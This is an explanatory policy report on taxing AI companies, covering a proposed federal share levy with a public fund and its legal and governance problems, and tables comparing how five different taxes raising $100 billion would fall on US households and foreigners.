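The US government has recently made money by buying shares. In August 2025, it converted grants to Intel into a 9.9% stake, paying $8.9 billion at $20.47 a share, according to American Companies. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) reported that the shares had risen by nearly 400% by July 2026, during a general rally in chip stocks. At that price, the stake would have been worth more than $40 billion. One lucky investment is weak evidence that later ones would make money, and taxpayers would have borne the loss if Intel had failed.

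Like a small levy, OpenAI's offer would take 5% of the company from its shareholders for no money, but they might get something else in return. Bearer-Friend and Polcz, in *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, call such voluntary deals a form of corruption in which companies buy relief from regulation. An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic described the offer to Axios as a "political move" to win favour with the administration. If the donation brought lighter rules or government contracts worth more than the $42.6 billion stake, the shareholders would gain overall, and rivals or the public would bear the cost. Reports of the talks don't mention any such promise, and a deal might need an act of Congress.

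### How much the fund could pay out

Sanders's office estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion at current share values, and that paying out 5% a year would give every American more than $1,000. The estimate implies that the AI businesses are worth about $14 trillion in total.

The levy could lower that total. If the fear of later levies and the higher cost of raising money reduced it by 20%, the fund would receive $5.6 trillion. Private shareholders would lose $8.4 trillion, or 60% of what they had, which is $2.8 trillion more than the fund would receive.

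Dividends may not cover the fund's yearly payments. A 5% payout from $7 trillion is $350 billion, but if AI companies paid dividends of 1%, the fund would receive only $70 billion, or about $200 per person. Under the bill, payouts mustn't require the fund to sell its shares. Bearer-Friend and Polcz suggest that it could regularly sell some without losing influence, and could also borrow against the rest. But if the fund sold 4% of its shares every year to cover the gap, it would own about a third of each company after ten years, unless it received more shares in the meantime.

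Households would bear some of the losses if AI companies lost value. Those that had come to rely on $1,000 a year would get $500 if share prices halved. Payments from Alaska's fund, which invests the state's oil revenue, fell from $3,284 per person in 2022 to $1,312 in 2023. Sanders's office says the companies would bear the losses, not the federal government. This is true in the sense that the government wouldn't have paid for the shares, and the bill forbids using the fund to rescue a failing AI company.

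Owning half of AI companies has one advantage for a person whose job is at risk. If AI replaces her and the companies' profits soar, the payments rise when she needs them. If AI falls short of expectations, the payments shrink, but she is more likely to have kept her job.

### Political control

The public's shares would come with votes, which a seven-member commission would use to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. Its representatives on company boards could put these goals ahead of profit, and other shareholders couldn't sue them for it.

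Decisions of this kind change who bears the tax. Suppose the new directors keep workers whom the company would have replaced with AI, and this permanently reduces profits by 10%. The private shareholders' half is now worth 45% of the company's original value, so they have lost 55%. The fund's half has also lost value, and the workers have gained.

American Action Forum fears that the government would use its seats for political ends and that companies would compete for favours from the White House. It also objects to one owner having seats at rival companies, which could hurt customers. A fund that owns half of four developers gains little when one of them cuts its prices to take business from the others, so it may prefer all four to keep their prices high. The bill forbids the commission to coordinate rivals, but American Action Forum doubts that anyone could enforce this when all the representatives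 have the same instructions.

Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that a government can't regulate AI companies neutrally while it owns them. He also thinks the funds in Norway and Alaska are poor models, because they hold money from resources those governments already owned or controlled (Leddy, *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*). Supporters answer that AI is a public resource too, because companies trained it on the public's writing, art and conversations.

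Bearer-Friend and Polcz compare the commission to the Federal Reserve. No more than four members could belong to one party, the President could remove them only for cause, and they would have to publish their votes. These rules offer some protection. But the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House would draw up all the lists of candidates, so a party that controlled both chambers would have a large say in who ran half of the AI industry.

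In a column excerpted by TaxProf Blog, Peter Coy asks how the fund should vote when the interests of investors and the public diverge. The bill puts its public goals first, though financial solvency is one of them. A fund that followed this strictly might have less money to pay out.

### Challenges in court

The US Constitution requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. Bearer-Friend and Polcz expect shareholders to argue that the levy is such a taking and also a "direct" tax, which Congress would have to divide among the states by population.

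If the courts ruled that the levy was a taking, the government would owe fair market value for the shares. The levy would then be a purchase, as in the table's first row. Shareholders would keep their rents, and the fund would start with a debt to taxpayers as large as its assets.

Bearer-Friend and Polcz reply that the meaning of a direct tax is far from settled and that governments have long accepted taxes in kind. In 1929, the Supreme Court let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells, which the state used to restore oyster beds. The case supports payment in something other than cash, but it is much weaker support for a federal tax that takes half the votes in a company.

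### Valuing private companies

A tax set as a fraction of a company's shares has a practical advantage over other taxes on wealth, because tax officials can collect half of an unlisted developer's shares without knowing what the developer is worth. The company must hand over the same proportion of each class of shares, so it can't give the fund only non-voting shares.

The fund does need a valuation when it decides how much to pay out. For unlisted companies, the bill allows the most recent transaction price, an appraisal or another reasonable method. Investors in a funding round may buy only a small part of a company, often with special protection if the company fails, so the price they pay can overstate what the other shares are worth. If the fund values its holdings at twice what they could sell for, a payout of 5% of the stated value is 10% of what the holdings are worth, and the fund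 shrinks unless the companies grow quickly.

Separating the AI business from the rest of a company would require more judgement. Alphabet uses Gemini in its search engine, and both run in the same data centres. Alphabet's shareholders would lose half of only what went into the AI company, so they would want it to start with as few valuable patents, contracts and customers as possible.

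## Which households pay when each tax raises the same revenue

When a tax falls on shareholders, which households end up poorer depends on who owns the shares. A tax that costs Alphabet's shareholders $1 billion, for example, would fall on billionaires, teachers saving for retirement and foreign governments, among others. When a tax raises prices or lowers wages, the households affected depend on who buys the products and who does the work.

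### Who owns company shares

Americans held a record 33% of their household wealth in stocks at the end of 2025, according to Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (2026). Most of these stocks belong to a small group. The main source on who owns them is a set of quarterly accounts from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Its *Distributional Financial Accounts Overview* explains that the accounts combine economy-wide totals with a household survey conducted only every three years, so the latest figures are partly forecasts.

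In early 2026, the bottom half of households by wealth owned 1.1% of the shares and mutual funds held by households, the next 40% owned 11.6%, and the top 10% owned the remaining 87% or so, according to the Federal Reserve. In the third quarter of 2025, the top 1% owned $28.3 trillion of shares, about half of the total, and the top 0.1% owned almost a quarter. Shares are more concentrated than household wealth overall, of which the top 1% owned 31.7% in the same quarter, according to CBS News.

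These figures leave out shares in employers' pension plans, which are spread more widely. The bottom half has 5.2% of the money in 401(k)-type plans, where each worker has an account, and 2.7% of the rights to traditional pensions. But these plans hold much less stock than households do, so including them raises the bottom half's share to only about 2%. A retired teacher with a traditional pension may lose nothing when share prices fall, because her employer owes her a fixed amount. Government plans hold about three-quarters of the stock in traditional pensions, so taxpayers may have to cover the loss.

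Estimates of how much US corporate stock foreigners own range from 18% to 42%. The U.S. Treasury's *Foreign Portfolio Holdings of U.S. Securities* (2026) gives 18% for June 2025. It excludes foreign companies' controlling stakes in American businesses, such as Siemens's stake in a US subsidiary, and its total counts both shares in investment funds and the company shares those funds own. *Who's Left to Tax* (Rosenthal and Mucciolo, 2024) includes the controlling stakes and gives 42% for 2022. Its estimate for listed companies, excluding those stakes, is 32%, which is probably the best guide for Nvidia or Alphabet.

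Foreigners held $3.1 trillion of shares in American computer and electronics makers, including chip makers. If a tax lowered the price of those shares by 10%, foreigners would lose about $310 billion.

Ownership of young AI companies is probably even more concentrated. Growiec and colleagues cite an estimate that the Gini coefficient for US stock ownership is above 0.9, on a scale where 0 means everyone owns the same amount and 1 means one person owns everything. They add that technology start-ups have even fewer owners.

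### Land, spending and wages

Real estate is spread more evenly than shares. Redfin's *The Top 20% of Earners Hold Nearly 60% of America’s Real Estate* breaks down the Federal Reserve's data by income instead of wealth. The bottom fifth of earners own 5.1% of household real estate, the next fifth 7.4% and the middle fifth 12.4%, so the bottom half own about 19%. The top fifth own 56.4%. These figures include buildings. Land alone may be more concentrated, because it makes up more of a home's price in expensive cities.

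Real estate is distributed differently when households are ranked by wealth instead of income. The bottom half by wealth owns $4.8 trillion of real estate, compared with $22.4 trillion for the next 40%. A retired couple with a small pension and a paid-off house, for example, ranks near the bottom by income but not by wealth.

Part of a land tax falls on shareholders, because companies own land too. Corporations own 8.9% of residential parcels in 500 US counties, and more than 20% in St. Louis, according to *New “Who Owns America” Report Maps Corporate Ownership of Residential Land* (McGeehan, 2025). They also own most offices, factories and data centres.

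Spending is the most evenly spread of all. The Bureau of Labor Statistics found that households in the highest fifth by income spent an average of $159,512 in 2025, about four times the $37,935 spent by those in the lowest fifth. The highest fifth's average income before tax was almost 16 times as large as the lowest fifth's, at $286,188 compared with $18,125.

The lowest fifth spends twice its income partly because it includes retired people living on savings and people having an unusually bad year. A consumption tax therefore looks harsher when economists measure it against one year's income than against lifetime earnings.

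Households buy much of their AI indirectly, through insurance and other products, but the survey's categories don't show how much AI went into each one. If every product used the same amount of AI per dollar, a token tax would fall on households in proportion to their total spending. Richer households would bear more than that if the products they buy use more AI per dollar.

### How to divide $100 billion

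This exercise compares five taxes that each raise $100 billion a year in the US. The results are illustrative, not forecasts. The first table shows how each kind of loss is divided among households, ranked by income.

| Who loses | Bottom half's share | Top 10%'s share | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 30% | 25% | Rounded from spending data |
| Workers in general | 15% | 35% | Assumed |
| Highly paid AI staff | 0% | 80% | Assumed |
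| Shareholders | 5% | 75% | Adjusted from ownership by wealth |
| Households that own land | 19% | 40% | Real estate data; top 10% assumed |
| Tenants | 60% | 5% | Assumed |

The shareholder figures need adjusting because the Federal Reserve's data on shares rank households by wealth rather than income. The wealthiest people tend to have high incomes, as the New York Fed notes, but the two groups aren't identical. The bottom half by income therefore probably owns somewhat more than 2% of shares, and the exercise uses 5%.

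Each tax has a low case, in which customers or tenants bear little of it, and a high case, in which they bear more. In both cases, foreigners own 30% of the affected companies. Households and companies together lose exactly what the government collects, so there is no excess burden.

- **Token tax on all use in the US.** In the low case, customers bear 20% and the owners of AI companies and their suppliers bear 80%. In the high case, customers bear 80%, owners 10% and workers 10%, because some employers that use AI sell at world prices and can't charge more.
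- **Source-based compute tax.** A quarter of the customers of US data centres are abroad. In the low case, customers bear 20% and company owners 80%. In the high case, customers bear 60%, company owners 20%, workers 10% and owners of land suitable for data centres 10%.
- **Tax on AI rents.** In the low case, company owners bear everything. In the high case, the tax also reaches normal returns. Owners then bear 60%, as in the study of the 2017 tax cut by Kennedy and colleagues, highly paid staff bear 20% and customers 20%. A quarter of the customers are abroad.
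- **Land value tax.** Households own 70% of land by value and companies own 30%. In the low case, landowners bear everything. In the high case, landlords who had been undercharging raise their rents, and tenants bear 20%.
- **Annual share levy on AI companies.** In the low case, shareholders bear everything because companies don't change their plans. In the high case, investors hold back until their return recovers. Shareholders bear 50%, customers 40% and highly paid staff 10%. A quarter of the customers are abroad.

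In the high case for the token tax, for example, the bottom half bears 30% of the customers' $80 billion, 15% of the workers' $10 billion and 5% of the $7 billion that American owners lose. That comes to about $26 billion.

### The five taxes compared

In each cell of this table, the first number is for the low case and the second for the high case. All numbers are percentages of the $100 billion, so each also gives the loss in billions of dollars. Foreigners include foreign shareholders and foreign customers.

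| Tax | US customers or tenants | US workers | US owners | Foreigners | Bottom half of US households | Top 10% of US households |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token tax | 20 / 80 | 0 / 10 | 56 / 7 | 24 / 3 | 9 / 26 | 47 / 29 |
| Compute tax | 15 / 45 | 0 / 10 | 56 / 24 | 29 / 21 | 7 / 18 | 46 / 29 |
| AI rents | 0 / 15 | 0 / 20 | 70 / 42 | 30 / 23 | 4 / 7 | 53 / 51 |
| Land value tax | 0 / 20 | 0 / 0 | 91 / 73 | 9 / 7 | 14 / 23 | 44 / 36 |
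| Share levy | 0 / 30 | 0 / 10 | 70 / 35 | 30 / 25 | 4 / 11 | 53 / 42 |

The tax on AI rents costs the bottom half of households least, whichever case is right. Economists like both this tax and the land value tax for their efficiency, but the land value tax costs the bottom half at least twice as much, even when landlords pass none of it on to tenants. This is because many people with modest incomes own homes, but few own much stock.

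The token tax has the widest range of outcomes because it is close to a tax on shareholders if AI companies absorb it and close to a sales tax if they pass it on. The column for workers also combines claims handlers, who can gain from a token tax, with investigators, who lose.

Foreigners could bear a larger share of the tax in a country that imports its AI. If France taxed tokens and foreign developers absorbed most of the tax, French residents would bear little of it.

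### The rates needed to raise $100 billion

Only some of these taxes could raise $100 billion today at the rates politicians have proposed. A tax on AI sales at the Casar bill's 3% rate would need more than $3.3 trillion of sales a year to raise that much, far more than the current market. A tax on data centres' electricity at Virginia's rate of 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour would need them to use more than twice as much electricity as the whole US does now.

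The other three taxes have larger bases. If Nvidia keeps earning at its latest quarterly rate, a 32% tax on its operating income alone would raise enough, though not all of that income is rent. Sanders's estimate implies that AI businesses are worth $14 trillion, so a levy on that value would need a rate of about 0.7% a year. *California Is Chasing Wealth That Has Feet*, an article in Progress and Poverty, a newsletter that supports land taxes, gives an estimate of about $8.14 trillion for California's land alone. A national land tax could therefore raise the money at well below 1% of land value.

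To raise $100 billion soon, a token tax would need a very high rate, and customers might respond by using much less AI. The equal-revenue comparison fits a future in which people and businesses spend far more on AI.

### The assumptions that matter most

Pass-through affects who pays the token and compute taxes more than anything else does. Moving from the low pass-through case to the high one raises the bottom half's share of the token tax by 17 percentage points. If the bottom half accounted for 25% of AI spending instead of 30%, its tax share would fall by at most four points.

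The biggest uncertainty for the tax on AI rents is who owns the companies. The top 10% of American households bear 62% of the tax if foreigners own 18% of the companies, and 44% if foreigners own 42%. The bottom half's share hardly changes, because those households own so little of the companies either way.

The result for land depends mostly on how much of the tax tenants bear. If they bear 20%, the share borne by the bottom half of households rises from 14% to 23%, since most tenants have modest incomes. Landlords in a competitive market shouldn't be able to pass the tax on, but the studies from New York and Berkeley are a reason to take the 20% case seriously.

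Under the share levy, the bottom half's portion of the burden depends most on whether investors expect the levy and build less, which would raise that portion from 4% to 11%. The top 10%'s portion depends more on foreign ownership, as it does under the tax on rents.

Customers bear a token tax year by year, but current landowners bear the whole loss from a permanent land tax at once. The table's annual figures for land spread that immediate loss over time.

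### Equal payments to everyone

Suppose the government divides the $100 billion equally among the 341 million people in the US, about $290 each. Poorer households tend to be smaller, so assume that the bottom half of households contains 40% of the people and the top 10% contains 13%. The bottom half then receives $40 billion and the top 10% $13 billion. The table shows what each group receives minus what it loses from the tax.

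| Tax | Bottom half's net gain, low / high case | Top 10%'s net loss, low / high case |
|---|---|---|
| Token tax | $31 billion / $14 billion | $34 billion / $16 billion |
| Compute tax | $33 billion / $22 billion | $33 billion / $16 billion |
| AI rents | $36 billion / $33 billion | $40 billion / $38 billion |
| Land value tax | $26 billion / $17 billion | $31 billion / $23 billion |
| Share levy | $36 billion / $29 billion | $40 billion / $29 billion |

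The bottom half gains in every case, even from a token tax that customers mostly bear. Poorer households spend a larger share of their income but fewer dollars, and everyone receives the same amount back.

How much a household gains or loses also depends on its size. In the token tax's high case, customers pay $80 billion, or about $590 for each of roughly 135 million households. A household in the lowest fifth that spends the average amount for its group pays about $270, or 1.5% of its income. One in the highest fifth pays about $1,150, or 0.4%. If the first household has two people, it receives about $590 and gains $310. If the second has three, it receives $880 and loses $270, before counting anything its members lose as workers or shareholders. A person who lives alone in the lowest fifth and spends $37,935 barely breaks even.

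Foreigners pay part of the tax but don't get the payments, so Americans as a group gain the amount that foreigners bear. This gain is $30 billion in the low case of the tax on AI rents and only $3 billion in the high case of the token tax.

The share levy's figures are calculated as if the public fund sells its new shares immediately and pays out the cash. If the fund instead keeps the shares and pays out 5% of their value each year, as under the Sanders bill, it distributes only $5 billion in the first year. The bottom half would receive $2 billion of that, less than it loses from the levy even in the low case. After ten years, the fund would hold $1 trillion of shares if prices didn't change, and it could pay out $50 billion a year, including $20 billion to the bottom half.

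### Other uses of the money

The bottom half can lose from the same token tax if the government uses the revenue differently. Suppose it cuts taxes on wages in proportion to earnings, and workers keep the whole benefit. The bottom half receives $15 billion from the cut. In the high case, it loses $26 billion from the token tax, so it is $11 billion worse off, while the top 10% receives $35 billion from the cut and is $6 billion better off after the token tax. Wamhoff and colleagues likewise call the use of the revenue a key to whether any tax response to AI succeeds.

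Equal payments do little for people who lose their jobs. A claims handler who earned $50,000 would get the same $290 as everyone else. If AI displaced two million people like her in a year, the same $100 billion could replace their full salaries for that year, but nothing would be left to compensate everyone else for higher prices.

Nakatani and Miyamoto also find that cutting the consumption tax raises total welfare the most in their main simulation of the US economy, although displaced unskilled workers can lose. They find that when machines can replace unskilled workers very easily, the best policy is to raise the consumption tax and give the extra revenue to those workers.

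Growiec and colleagues expect universal payments to reduce inequality for the longest time if taxes on capital fund them. Payments tied to capital income would keep up with hardware owners' growing income, while fixed payments would fall further behind.
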